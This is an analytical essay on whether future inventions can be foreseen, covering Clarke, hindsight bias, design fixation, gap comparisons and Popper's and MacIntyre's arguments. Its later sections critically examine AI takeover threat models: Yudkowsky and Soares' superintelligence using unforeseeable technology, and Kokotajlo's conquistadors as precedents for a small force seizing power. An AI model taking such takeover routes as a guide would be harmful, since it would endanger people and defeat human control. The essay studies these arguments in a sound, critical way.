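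Another of Clarke's examples has the same form. In 1926 a Professor Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine contains less than 1,500. He concluded that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon, because the explosive could not lift itself. His arithmetic was right, but a rocket burns its fuel close to the Earth and sends only the payload on to the Moon. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had already worked out how to do this, and Bickerton could have looked up their work.

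### Comte and the stars

Comte's claim that we could never know what the stars are made of reflects something closer to a real gap in knowledge. The American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction* quotes his reasoning that we can study the stars only by "simple visual observations", which he thought could reveal shapes, sizes and movements, but not chemistry. He was right that astronomers would have to rely on light, but he underestimated how much they could learn from it.

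When a gas is hot enough, each element in it gives off its own set of colours, which a prism spreads out into bright lines. A cooler gas in front of a hotter source absorbs those same colours and leaves dark lines. Nobody had worked this out by 1835. *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) traces the discovery. Joseph Fraunhofer studied the dark lines in sunlight in 1814, and by 1823 he had found that Sirius and Betelgeuse had different spectra. In 1849 Léon Foucault noticed that two dark lines in sunlight matched bright lines in his laboratory. In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff concluded from the same match that the Sun contains sodium.

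Hearnshaw suggests that Comte's one small mistake was not reading Fraunhofer, whose papers contained the first clues, but those clues were only some unexplained dark lines. William Henry Fox Talbot would have been more useful, because he had suggested in 1826 that a glance at the spectrum of a flame might replace a laborious chemical analysis. Someone who had read both men could have guessed that a star's light might reveal its chemistry, though they couldn't have shown the vital fact that Fraunhofer's dark lines meant the same as the bright lines in a flame. So Clarke goes too far when he writes that no one could have imagined the spectroscope, because people already had part of the idea.

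A missing fact doesn't always prevent a forecast. The physicist Ernest Rutherford mocked people who expected to harness atomic energy. According to Clarke, he overlooked the possibility of a nuclear reaction that would release more energy than it took to start. Leo Szilard didn't know of a suitable reaction either when he filed his patent, but he had asked what would happen if an element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed. He could therefore describe the fact he needed before anyone found it.

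In a later talk, Clarke used "failure of imagination" more loosely. His example was a British Post Office engineer who saw no need for the telephone because the country had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer needed no undiscovered physics to foresee how people would use a device that already existed, so his mistake isn't evidence that the device itself was hard to foresee.

### Drawing aliens and designing cups

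People also tend to fall back on familiar ideas when they are free to invent. In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward published experiments in which students drew animals from another planet. Most of the creatures had limbs, sense organs, and matching left and right sides. This was still true when Ward told students to use their wildest imagination, and he found the same tendency among science fiction authors.

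A later experiment by Ward's group found that people often base imaginary animals on the real ones they think of most readily. Thirty students each listed the first 20 real animals that came to mind, which gave 147 different animals, with cats on 28 of the lists. Another 71 students imagined a planet very different from Earth, drew one of its animals and wrote down what had influenced them. Of these, 45 (63%) named at least one particular Earth animal as an influence. They named 32 different animals, 29 of which were on the first group's lists, and the animals that came to mind most readily were generally the ones people used most. Ward's explanation is that inventing something is hard work, so people usually take the first example they remember and alter it.

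Other researchers have used versions of the task. *Creative Cognition* (2019) used a similar prompt and reports the same reliance on prior knowledge. In *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, researchers gave Russian and Emirati participants 12 minutes for the task and scored their creatures for symmetry, two eyes and four limbs.

The wording of the task may cause some of the effect. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* criticizes experiments of this kind for reminding people of familiar examples, so its own participants worked from abstract shapes. Ward showed that the drawings resembled Earth animals, but he couldn't show that they were wrong, because there is no right answer to compare them with. Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times on Earth, so an alien with eyes may be a sensible forecast.

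In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith published experiments in which student designers, working alone, had to come up with a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some of them also saw a picture of an existing solution, and they tended to copy its features, including its flaws. For instance, the example coffee cup had a straw, and students put straws in their own designs even though the instructions prohibited them. Jansson and Smith called this effect design fixation and defined it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" (quoted in *Where next for fixation*, 2017).

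The groups were small. One experiment had 31 final-year mechanical engineering students, of whom 16 saw the example and 15 did not, according to EdrawSoft's *Design fixation*, an anonymous summary of the paper. Not all later studies have found the same effect, but in one experiment engineering professors who teach design also copied an example, and only partly noticed they were doing it.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. The example may stop people from thinking of other ideas, or, as *Exposure effects in design idea generation* suggests, it may just change how likely each idea is to come to mind. This matters for forecasting because if people are only less likely to think of the unusual design, asking more people or giving them more time should eventually produce it. If the example stops them from thinking of it at all, asking more people who have seen the same example won't help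 much.

### Hindsight

Once we know that an invention worked, we struggle to remember how doubtful it looked beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an obscure war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. His participants all read the same account and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. He told some groups that a particular outcome had happened, a different one for each group.

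Fischhoff asked people to estimate how likely different outcomes of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas had been. Those who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised estimates of a Gurkha victory from about a fifth to nearly two-fifths. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still rated its likelihood too high.

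People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Clarke had noticed something similar among opponents of space flight. In a passage reproduced by Arsov, he marvels at how quickly they could switch from "It's impossible" to "I said it could be done all the time".

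For inventions, the bias may be even stronger than in Fischhoff's experiment. He gave everyone the four possible outcomes, but nobody in 1835 had a list of future inventions with the spectroscope on it. We now know what was invented and that it worked, so we can pick out the observations that led to it and ignore the many that led nowhere. Hearnshaw specifies that Fraunhofer's lines were clues "in hindsight". What people wrote at the time is a better guide. *Spectroscopy—So What?* says that even decades after Fraunhofer, the ability to look inside such distant bodies was something of a shock. The astronomer Norman Lockyer wrote in 1873 that "we can take the very Sun itself to pieces".

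Hindsight also makes it easier to accuse someone of a failure of nerve. Jet airliners were crossing the Atlantic when Clarke described the conclusion that Newcomb missed as "inescapable". In 1903 the evidence was more mixed. Maxim had wrecked his machine and given up, Lilienthal had died in a crash, and Langley's full-size aeroplane fell into the Potomac twice that autumn and winter. It was reasonable to doubt that anyone would fly soon, but Newcomb was wrong to claim he had a proof.

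Collections of famous bad predictions, by contrast, make the past look less foreseeable than it was, because they leave out the sceptics who were right. Newcomb recalls that Congress once paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off explosives in the sky, while the public ridiculed scientists who called the plan absurd. The scientists were right, but hardly anyone quotes them.

### What a research community can add

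The drawing and design experiments are a poor guide to what decades of collective research can produce, though they are better evidence about where people start. A student with a pencil and 12 minutes has far fewer resources than a research community. She can't build what she draws or measure how it performs, and no rival points out her mistakes.

Like Ward's students, Roger Bacon began with an animal he knew and gave his flying machine beating wings, as did many later designers. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. Around 1800 George Cayley separated the two, so that a fixed wing could provide the lift and something else the thrust. A century later the Wright brothers tested about two hundred wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which could reveal flaws that a drawing might not show.

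People can also use theory to reach results they cannot picture. The systematic review *Imagination and the creative process* found twenty studies that included mental images or representations in their definition of imagination. But James Clerk Maxwell didn't need to picture a radio set to work out in the 1860s that electromagnetic waves should exist. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in his laboratory about twenty years later.

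The study of starlight needed theory, instruments and criticism. Kirchhoff could say that the Sun contained sodium but not how much. Hearnshaw lists what astronomers needed to measure amounts, including photographic plates, better gratings, laboratory measurements of spectral lines and Meghnad Saha's 1920 theory of how atoms in a hot gas lose electrons. Astronomers also corrected each other's errors. In 1864 William Huggins and William Miller reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, but four were mistakes. No one working alone in 1835 could have imagined the whole chain of advances, and most of them depended on discoveries made after Comte's death. So the eventual success doesn't show that Comte's contemporaries could have foreseen it, even if they had pooled everything they knew.

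A community can also share a wrong starting point. In the early 1920s most astronomers thought the stars had much the same mix of elements as the Earth. In her 1925 doctoral thesis Cecilia Payne found that hydrogen and helium were far more abundant than anything else, but she doubted the result, possibly on the advice of Henry Norris Russell, a leading astronomer who had reviewed her work. Four years later Russell published his own analysis, in which he also found that the Sun was mostly hydrogen.

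## What do comparisons with earlier ages show?

Many writers argue from a comparison rather than from the record of old forecasts. They pick people who could not have imagined, understood or resisted what a better-equipped group had, and conclude that we are in the same position relative to a future civilisation or machine. Such a *gap comparison* has two premises. The first is a claim about the example, such as that nobody in the 10th century would have expected an air conditioner to work. The second is that the gap between us and the future resembles the gap in the example.

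The second premise is hard to judge unless we know what kind of gap it involves. A builder who has never heard of electricity lacks knowledge, an army without guns lacks military power, and a chimpanzee lacks the mental capacity to follow an explanation. Any of these gaps can occur without the others.

### The air conditioner

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. He understands the problem and might think of running water from a nearby river over an indoor surface. But if you showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, without running the machine or explaining it, he wouldn't recognize it as a good solution. Yudkowsky calls our century *strongly uncontainable* from the 11th century's standpoint, because we can succeed with options that people then "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't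 understand" from a glimpse.

An air conditioner moves heat out of a room by pumping a fluid around a closed loop. A compressor squeezes the fluid while it is a gas, which heats it. The hot gas then passes through an outdoor coil, where it gives off heat and condenses. A narrow valve lowers the pressure, and the liquid evaporates in an indoor coil, which makes the coil cold. A fan blows the room's air past the cold coil.

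The householder could follow much of this. He knew about fans, and people in hot countries had long kept water cool in porous jars, which lose heat as water evaporates through the clay. But he didn't know that compressing a gas heats it or that a liquid boils more easily at low pressure. Without those facts, he would see the compressor as a pointless pump and have no reason to expect the coil to be cold. He also didn't know how electricity could drive the pump.

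Scientists discovered the missing facts well before anyone built an air conditioner. McGill University's history of the modern air conditioner includes Benjamin Franklin, who in 1758 worked with the chemist John Hadley to cool a thermometer by repeatedly wetting it with ether and blowing on it with bellows. Ice formed on the bulb, and Franklin remarked that one could freeze a man to death this way on a warm summer's day. Comparing only the 10th century with the 20th leaves out Franklin, who might have passed the recognition test more than 140 years before Willis Carrier designed the first modern air conditioner in 1902.

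People also cooled their houses without knowing the missing facts. According to Foreman, rich Romans ran cold water through pipes in their walls, and Middle Eastern architects built wind catchers, towers that funnel breezes into rooms. The Chinese had rotary fans by the second century and started driving them with water under the Song dynasty, which began in 960. So some people were beginning to have mechanical cooling in the 10th century.

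Steadman's *Renaissance air conditioning* describes a more elaborate machine with two large tanks under the floor, one above the other. As water rises in the upper tank, it pushes air through tubes in the walls and out of the mouths of sculpted heads. When the upper tank is full, a siphon drains it into the lower tank, which a second siphon empties. A system of this kind was installed under the Villa d'Este near Rome in the 1560s. The man who may have suggested it had read Hero of Alexandria, a first-century Greek engineer, and a 10th-century reader of Hero could have understood the plans.

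None of these methods could match a modern air conditioner on a humid night, so Yudkowsky may still be right about the best method. How much that matters depends on the purpose. Water and siphons could make a cardinal's afternoon quite pleasant, but they couldn't have kept a vaccine frozen.

### Ploughs, cranes and clean hands

The air conditioner is one example, but the comparison is usually meant to support a broader claim that most practical problems now have best solutions that a 10th-century expert could not have verified. Testing this would mean listing problems without thinking about the answers, looking up the best modern solution to each, and asking how much of it an informed person in the 10th century would have accepted. Nobody seems to have done this. The judgements below are guesses, but they suggest that the results would be mixed.

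| Modern solution | What a 10th-century expert could follow from a drawing | What he would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steel plough | The blade cuts the soil and a curved board turns it over | Very little |
| Tower crane | The arm, pulleys, hook and counterweight | The motor, and the strength of steel |
| Bicycle | The pedals, chain and wheels | Why the rider doesn't fall off |
| Air conditioner | The fan and the pipes | How pressure affects temperature, and electricity |
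| Washing hands before delivering a baby | The whole procedure | Germs |
| Satellite navigation | Almost nothing | Radio, orbits and atomic clocks |

The plough passes the recognition test, because farmers already had ploughs that worked the same way. The crane mostly passes too, because the Romans lifted stone with pulleys and treadwheels. A builder would see what each part of a tower crane was for, though he might expect such a thin frame to buckle. If Yudkowsky had chosen a crane instead of an air conditioner, readers would have concluded that people in the 10th century could understand our technology rather well.

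Hand-washing fails the test even though it is the simplest thing in the table. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis told doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic, many of whom came straight from dissecting corpses, to wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The share of mothers who died fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June. Many of his colleagues still rejected his explanation, partly because germ theory was not yet established and they could not see how a trace of matter on the hands could kill. So even a simple design can be unrecognisable if it depends on a fact that people don't know.

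The number of years between the two groups isn't a reliable guide either. By Clarke's guesses, Archimedes could have understood a diesel engine more than 2,000 years before it was invented, but a physicist of 1890 would have rejected an atomic bomb only 55 years before it was built. If he is roughly right, how far ahead we look matters less than whether the machine depends on a kind of phenomenon we haven't discovered. We can't tell from the air conditioner whether many such phenomena remain.

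Choosing only successes creates a similar problem. A Lawfare article on Yudkowsky's later work presents the argument that aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed unattainable but physics permitted them, so a machine cleverer than us may be possible too. All three turned out to be possible, but a fair list of things that once seemed unattainable would also include perpetual motion machines and the elixir of life. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten complains of the same habit in people who dismiss warnings about AI. They cite one failed prediction as though it proved that all predictions fail, and are confused when reminded of ones that succeeded.

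### If the observer can try the machine

Clarke and Yudkowsky seem to disagree about the same piece of physics. A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel, so it depends on one of the facts that Yudkowsky's householder lacks. Yet Clarke thought Archimedes would see how the engine worked.

Yudkowsky and Clarke could both be right, because Yudkowsky's householder has only a sketch, while Clarke's Archimedes has the engine itself. Archimedes can take it apart, feel that the cylinder gets hot and guess that compression has something to do with the heat.

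In a middle case, the observer gets no explanation but can build the machine and see what happens. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* mentions a thought experiment from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025), in which someone teaches an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. Even if the smith doubted every step, he could still feel the cold once the refrigerator was running.

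In practice he would struggle to get that far, because he would need gas-tight pipes, a suitable fluid and something to drive the compressor for hours at a time. A 20th-century engineer stranded in the year 950 would have much the same trouble, despite knowing exactly why an air conditioner works. Part of our advantage over the 10th century is therefore our mines, factories and chemical plants. The comparison is between two whole economies, so it doesn't show what a single well-informed mind could do with 10th-century tools.

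When people can build a design, a trial may prove the theorists wrong. Around 1900 many physicists expected Guglielmo Marconi to fail to send radio signals across the Atlantic. Radio waves travel in straight lines and the Earth is curved, so the signal should have gone off into space. But in early 1902 he received signals on a ship more than 2,000 miles from his transmitter in Cornwall. Later that year Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside each suggested that an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere was bending the waves back down.

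Marconi's case is better evidence than the air conditioner because it actually happened. Informed people knew his whole plan and rejected it because they were missing a fact, which Marconi didn't know either. Yudkowsky describes an agent that uses secret knowledge to devise a plan that others can't recognise, whereas Marconi tried something that should have failed according to the best theory of the day. An inventor can therefore surprise informed people through persistence, without knowing more than they do.

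The reaction of Semmelweis's colleagues shows that a trial may also fail to convince people. Anyone who touches a cold coil can feel that it is cold, but a fall in a hospital's death rate might have had other causes, and such rates had risen and fallen before.

Whether the test should allow a trial depends on its purpose. If a friend hands you a strange design, you can build it to see whether it works, but to predict what an enemy will do, you need to recognise the plan before he carries it out, so Yudkowsky's stricter test is the right one in that case.

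### The Aztecs and Spanish weapons

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task, to attack with technology that we didn't think was possible. In a passage that Quirk quotes, they compare this to "the Aztecs facing down guns" and say it is what has usually happened when groups with different levels of technology met.

The example combines a gap in knowledge with a gap in military power. It suggests that the Aztecs could not have imagined guns and that this is why they lost. The first claim is plausible, since they had no gunpowder, but the second is much more doubtful.

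Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who warns that he is not a historian, describes the conquest of the Aztecs in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000 people, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. After about eight months of living with Spanish weapons, the Aztecs knew what guns did. They rose against the Spaniards and drove them out of the city at night, and the Spaniards lost many men.

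Cortés came back the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, mostly from peoples who resented Aztec rule. On these figures, Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlán, and the rest fought mainly with weapons the Aztecs had known all their lives.

The Aztecs also adapted to the guns. The Florentine Codex, a 16th-century history that Indigenous scholars compiled with the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, describes warriors who learned to zigzag and to crouch when a cannon was about to fire. They could do this without knowing the chemistry of gunpowder. If someone had shown them only the recipe (charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre) in 1518, they would have had no reason to expect an explosion. So guns would have failed Yudkowsky's test beforehand, but the Aztecs understood their effect after a few battles.

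Kokotajlo says that Spanish technology was better but "not overwhelming". Armoured men could still be killed, and gunpowder ran short. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He also credits the conquistadors' strategic and diplomatic skill. They knew whom to ally with and which promises they could break, perhaps because Spain and Portugal had been conquering islands and ports for generations. He admits that this is a guess. The case of the 500 warriors is also imaginary, so it illustrates his view of technology's role but can't confirm it.

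The role of disease is harder to settle. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlán only after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out, so it can't explain how he got into the city or seized the emperor. It may well explain why his second attack succeeded, although it killed people on both sides. In Peru, a devastating plague and a civil war had already weakened the Inca empire when Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers. After readers raised the point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then read three large history books and withdrew the limit. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said the reading had left his overall opinion unchanged.

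His best evidence that conquest didn't require an epidemic is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Albuquerque succeeded without help from plague or civil war, even though his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. But this is the only case without an epidemic, and it also had the most modest goal, since Albuquerque only wanted to hold ports. It is therefore weak evidence about whether Cortés could have taken an empire of several million healthy people.

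Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked these men. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted a third such conqueror at around the same time, which led him to Albuquerque. That the prediction succeeded is fair evidence against pure luck. But he was looking for another success, and a search for failures would have found some too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520 with a force about half the size of his, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men who had the same kinds of weapons. Only four people from that march are known to have returned to Spanish territory. Albuquerque also failed in 1513, when the defenders of Aden beat off his attack.

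Spanish technology was the same in Florida as in Mexico, so something else must explain much of the difference in outcome. Florida had no empire whose ruler the Spanish could take hostage and no great capital whose subjects were eager to revolt. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can win without godlike technology, which is almost the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs to illustrate. If he is right, the conquest shows the danger of clever alliances and modest advantages, and is little evidence about weapons that nobody could have imagined.

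Smallpox is the closest thing in the story to an unforeseeable weapon, because it did enormous damage through microbes that nobody on either side knew about. But the Spaniards hadn't designed it and couldn't control it, so it doesn't show what a better-informed group can do on purpose.

### The chimpanzee

Yudkowsky's householder could learn how an air conditioner works, because he has the same kind of brain as a modern engineer and a patient teacher could take him through pressure, evaporation and electricity. A chimpanzee might learn to press the button that cools the room, but no explanation would help it understand the compressor. Comparisons with chimpanzees are therefore about mental capacity, and they are meant to suggest that some future technologies would remain incomprehensible to us even after a full explanation.

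Chimpanzees do understand some tools. In the wild they crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with twigs. In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung bananas out of reach and watched captive chimpanzees stack crates to get them. The chimpanzees could see what the crates were for, but their towers were so unsteady that Köhler thought they had almost no grasp of what makes a stack stand up. They were a bit like someone who sees what a television does but has no idea how it works.

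It is much less clear that anything is as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. People can write things down, divide a long argument into steps and check each one. With enough paper, a person could in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can. They might still not understand it, since you can follow every step of a calculation without knowing what it is for. But a chimpanzee can't even follow the steps, so the comparison may leave out the ability that makes us different.

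The air conditioner example also exaggerates how much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans comes from brains. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains much like ours made tools of stone, wood and bone and could not have built a compressor either. To isolate the effect of mental capacity, we would have to compare chimpanzees with humans who had inherited no technology. That gap is real, but it is far smaller than the one between a chimpanzee and an engineer with a library and a factory.

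A parable about the power of brains in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, illustrates how someone can miss a whole route to a goal. Two million years ago, some gods are playing a game with the species they have made. The god of the hominids says that his creatures will walk on the Moon. The redwood-god objects that an animal can't think its way into orbit, and would need a metabolism that purifies rocket fuel. He considers only what a hominid's body could produce, and overlooks that hominids will build the rocket outside their bodies.

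The parable relies on hindsight, though, since the choice of hominids depends on knowing that they would win. When a bacteria-god remarks that brains have not been much of an advantage so far, he is right on the evidence he has. Whales and elephants also have large brains, and they have never built a rocket.

Chess is a cleaner example of a gap in ability, because both players know all the rules. Yudkowsky notes that if you could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it did. A beginner therefore can't foresee its moves. But if you show him the whole of a short forced win, he can check every reply and see that it ends in checkmate, even though he couldn't have found the plan himself. People can therefore recognise a strategy that they lack the ability to find, when they know the facts and the plan is short enough to check.

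The beginner also knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the board, even if it may beat him in a way he never imagined. And his surprise doesn't show that the program is more intelligent than he is. Yudkowsky notes that a program less capable than a human overall can still be unpredictable if it searches among moves that people tend to overlook.

People who use these comparisons often combine them into one argument. People in the 10th and 20th centuries had equally good brains, so knowledge alone was enough to make 20th-century methods unrecognisable to someone from the 10th. A mind that also had a better brain should be able to surprise us even more. This is reasonable if the mind has learned facts that we lack, but a better brain doesn't supply those facts by itself. Marconi found out that radio waves could cross the ocean by building a transmitter, but a cleverer physicist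 who ran no experiment might still have concluded that they couldn't.

### Ten surprised centuries

A more systematic version of the argument uses many centuries instead of one striking case. People in every century from the 10th to the 19th would have been surprised by the technology of the next, so it would be odd if we were the first exception.

The 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a probability from such a run. Suppose that people in every century have the same chance *p* of being surprised by the next century. We don't know *p*, so we begin by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of ten surprises in a row is *p*¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all the values of *p*. The chance of eleven in a row is *p*¹¹, which averages 1/12. Given ten surprises, then, the chance of an eleventh is 1/12 divided by 1/11, which is 11/12,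 or about 92%. In general, after *s* surprises in *n* centuries, the rule gives a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for another surprise in the next.

The answer depends heavily on how we divide up the past. If we count a thousand years as one millennium with a surprise, the chance of a surprise in the next millennium is 2/3. If we count the same thousand years as a hundred decades, each with a surprise, the chance of a surprise in the next decade is 101/102. The chance of a whole century without a surprise is one in 12 if we count by centuries, but about one in 50 trillion if we count by decades.

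Laplace's rule also treats the centuries as alike, regardless of their order, so it leaves out changes over time that could affect how many surprises we should expect. There were many research laboratories in the 19th century and none in the 11th, which is a reason to expect more surprises now. But we have also tested our physics far more thoroughly than anyone had in the 11th century, which may be a reason to expect fewer.

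Perpetual motion shows how Laplace's rule neglects evidence other than the track record. Inventors have been designing wheels meant to turn forever since at least the 12th century, and none has worked. With no successes in the nine centuries to the end of the 20th, the rule gives a 1/11 chance, or 9%, of success in the next century. Physicists would put the chance far lower, because such a machine would break laws that have survived every test.

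Even if we accept the 92%, it is only the chance of at least one unexpected invention, a standard low enough that all ten centuries meet it. If we count only inventions on the scale of electricity, perhaps two of the ten centuries would qualify, and the rule would give 3/12, or 25%. If those were the two most recent, we might reasonably think 25% too low, but then we would be relying on a trend, which the rule ignores.

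House cooling itself gives a very different result. Educated people in each century could probably have recognised the methods that the next century used to cool houses. A 19th-century engineer would have understood Carrier's machine, because inventors had been building compression refrigerators since the 1830s. If so, none of the ten centuries produced an unrecognisable method, and the chance that the next century will is 1/12, or 8%. Yet a 10th-century householder would not have recognised the air conditioner. A long series of steps can end in something that would have baffled people at the start, even if each step made sense to the people just before it.

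The gap that Yudkowsky describes is about a thousand years wide, so the period from the 10th century to the 20th contains only one example of it, even though people in each of ten centuries were surprised by what came later. The argument is therefore stronger for the very distant future than for the next hundred years, unless someone can show that a thousand years' worth of discoveries will arrive in a much shorter time.

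### "We would see it coming"

Gap comparisons are most useful against the complacent claim that if a far better way of doing something were possible, experts would already expect it to work. Marconi's transmitter refutes this claim, since one real exception is enough. Imaginary cases such as the air conditioner can't refute it by themselves, but they make it easy to see how well-informed people can have a complete design in front of them and still be wrong.

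The milder claim that experts would usually foresee a radically advanced technology is harder to refute, because it allows for a few striking exceptions. To judge it, we would need to know how often experts recognised a good design and how often they failed to. Clarke went too far in the other direction when he wrote, in the chapter that Fabius Maximus reprints, "The real future is not logically foreseeable." Tsiolkovsky used known physics to work out how a rocket could leave the Earth, and rockets later did so.

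Comparisons with earlier ages can't establish that any particular power exists. Someone in the year 950 might have hoped that his descendants would have machines that cool a house in summer, and someone else that they would have a potion that makes them immortal. Neither could have said how it would work, but both could have argued that because their own age knew things that would have astonished the ancients, later ages would know things that would astonish them. That argument supports both hopes equally, yet a thousand years later we have the cooling machine and not the potion.

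Even when a hope like this comes true, the comparison doesn't show what the result will be worth. Alchemists who expected later ages to make gold from other metals were right in a sense. In 1980, physicists in California used a particle accelerator to turn a tiny amount of bismuth into gold, but the process cost vastly more than the gold was worth.

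## Can it be proved that some inventions are unpredictable?

Comparisons with earlier ages can at best show that future inventions will probably surprise us. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain discoveries are logically impossible to predict, however much skill, data or money a forecaster has. If they are right, we can know this without looking at the historical record.

### Popper's argument

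The best-known version comes from Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which we can work out its future course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, goes through the argument's five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
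2. No rational or scientific method lets us predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore can't predict the course of history.
4. So there can't be a theory of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. Historicism aims at exactly such a theory, so it fails.

Popper mainly had in mind grand theories such as Marx's, in which feudalism must give way to capitalism and capitalism to socialism. Mises Wire mentions the reply that Marx described only tendencies, but that would only mean Popper had picked a bad example. Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible, and that economists can sometimes say what will happen under particular conditions.

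McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control. But he was arguing against the Marquis de Condorcet, who had predicted a few years earlier that farmers would get more food from less land and that people would choose to have fewer children. Although Condorcet knew nothing about artificial fertiliser or the contraceptive pill, he expected people to find solutions, and he came closer to the truth than Malthus did.

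So the third step doesn't follow from the first two. Knowledge can strongly influence history even if some features of history would turn out much the same whatever people discovered. Not knowing what will be discovered undermines a forecast only if the forecast depends on the details of those discoveries.

### Predicting your own results

Popper found the second step convincing in itself, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He also said he had a formal proof of it, which rests on the claim that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

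Suppose a computer starts a calculation at noon that will finish at one o'clock, and we immediately ask it what the answer will be. If it works this out by going through its own steps, it will finish at one o'clock at the earliest. If it finds a short cut and prints the answer at half past twelve, it already has the result by then. Either way, it can't predict the result before it has it. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole societies, since a group of scientists and machines that share their work is just a larger predictor.

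McDonough explains Popper's belief in the second step differently. Popper thought the world was more like a cloud, which is always changing shape, than a clock, which behaves regularly. That would make discoveries hard to predict in the way that next month's weather is, which is a practical difficulty rather than a logical one. The argument about predictors is more ambitious because it is meant to apply even to a machine that runs like clockwork.

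But it establishes less than Popper needed. His sentence about tomorrow is true because of the word "only", since something we know today isn't something we shall only know tomorrow. It doesn't follow that we know nothing today about tomorrow's knowledge. A doctor who sends a blood sample to a laboratory on Monday may know that she will find out by Friday whether the patient is anaemic. She may even be fairly sure from his symptoms that he is.

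Predictors can make rough forecasts of their own results too. If a chess program has an hour to choose a move, the move that ranks highest after one second will often still rank highest at the end. Like a weather forecast, the early answer is sometimes wrong. Popper's argument rules out a guaranteed and complete account of results that the predictor hasn't reached yet, but no technology forecaster promises that.

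### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more concrete argument, using an example he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, a man tells a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When the companion asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that his prediction can't come true, because he has just invented the wheel. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to contain it.

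The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* explains that this is one of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre cited to undermine the authority of bureaucrats who claim to predict how people will behave. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, had objected that an earlier argument of MacIntyre's would make any science of society impossible. MacIntyre doesn't go that far in *After Virtue*, where he thinks that historians may be able to explain a discovery after it is made, even though nobody could have predicted it.

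MacIntyre says "radically new" because people have predicted some inventions. He argues that anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two ideas, so the concept of a flying machine is new but not radically new.

The wheel probably doesn't pass this test. Anyone who has seen a log roll and dragged a sledge can combine those two ideas as well. People were also spinning thread with a small weighted disc on a stick thousands of years before they had carts. If the wheel only combines older ideas, MacIntyre's own example isn't radically new. If it is radically new, he needs to explain why the flying machine isn't. The joke in his story also works for inventions that aren't radically new. If the Stone Age man had fully described a minor improvement to a flint scraper, he would have invented that too.

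MacIntyre's second argument comes from mathematics. He says a computer program could predict which unproved statements mathematicians will prove in the next ten years only if it could tell provable statements from unprovable ones. But in 1936 the logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can do this for every statement in any system rich enough to include arithmetic. MacIntyre concludes that, as a matter of logic, nobody can predict the future of mathematics.

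This argument fails because Church's result is about procedures that get every statement right. MacIntyre asks his program to pick out only some of the statements that mathematicians will prove, and a program that named one of them correctly would be enough. The ten-year limit weakens the argument further. Suppose no proof written in that time will be longer than a billion symbols. There are only finitely many strings that short, so a computer could in principle check them all and list every statement with such a proof. It would never finish in practice, but MacIntyre claimed that the program was logically impossible.

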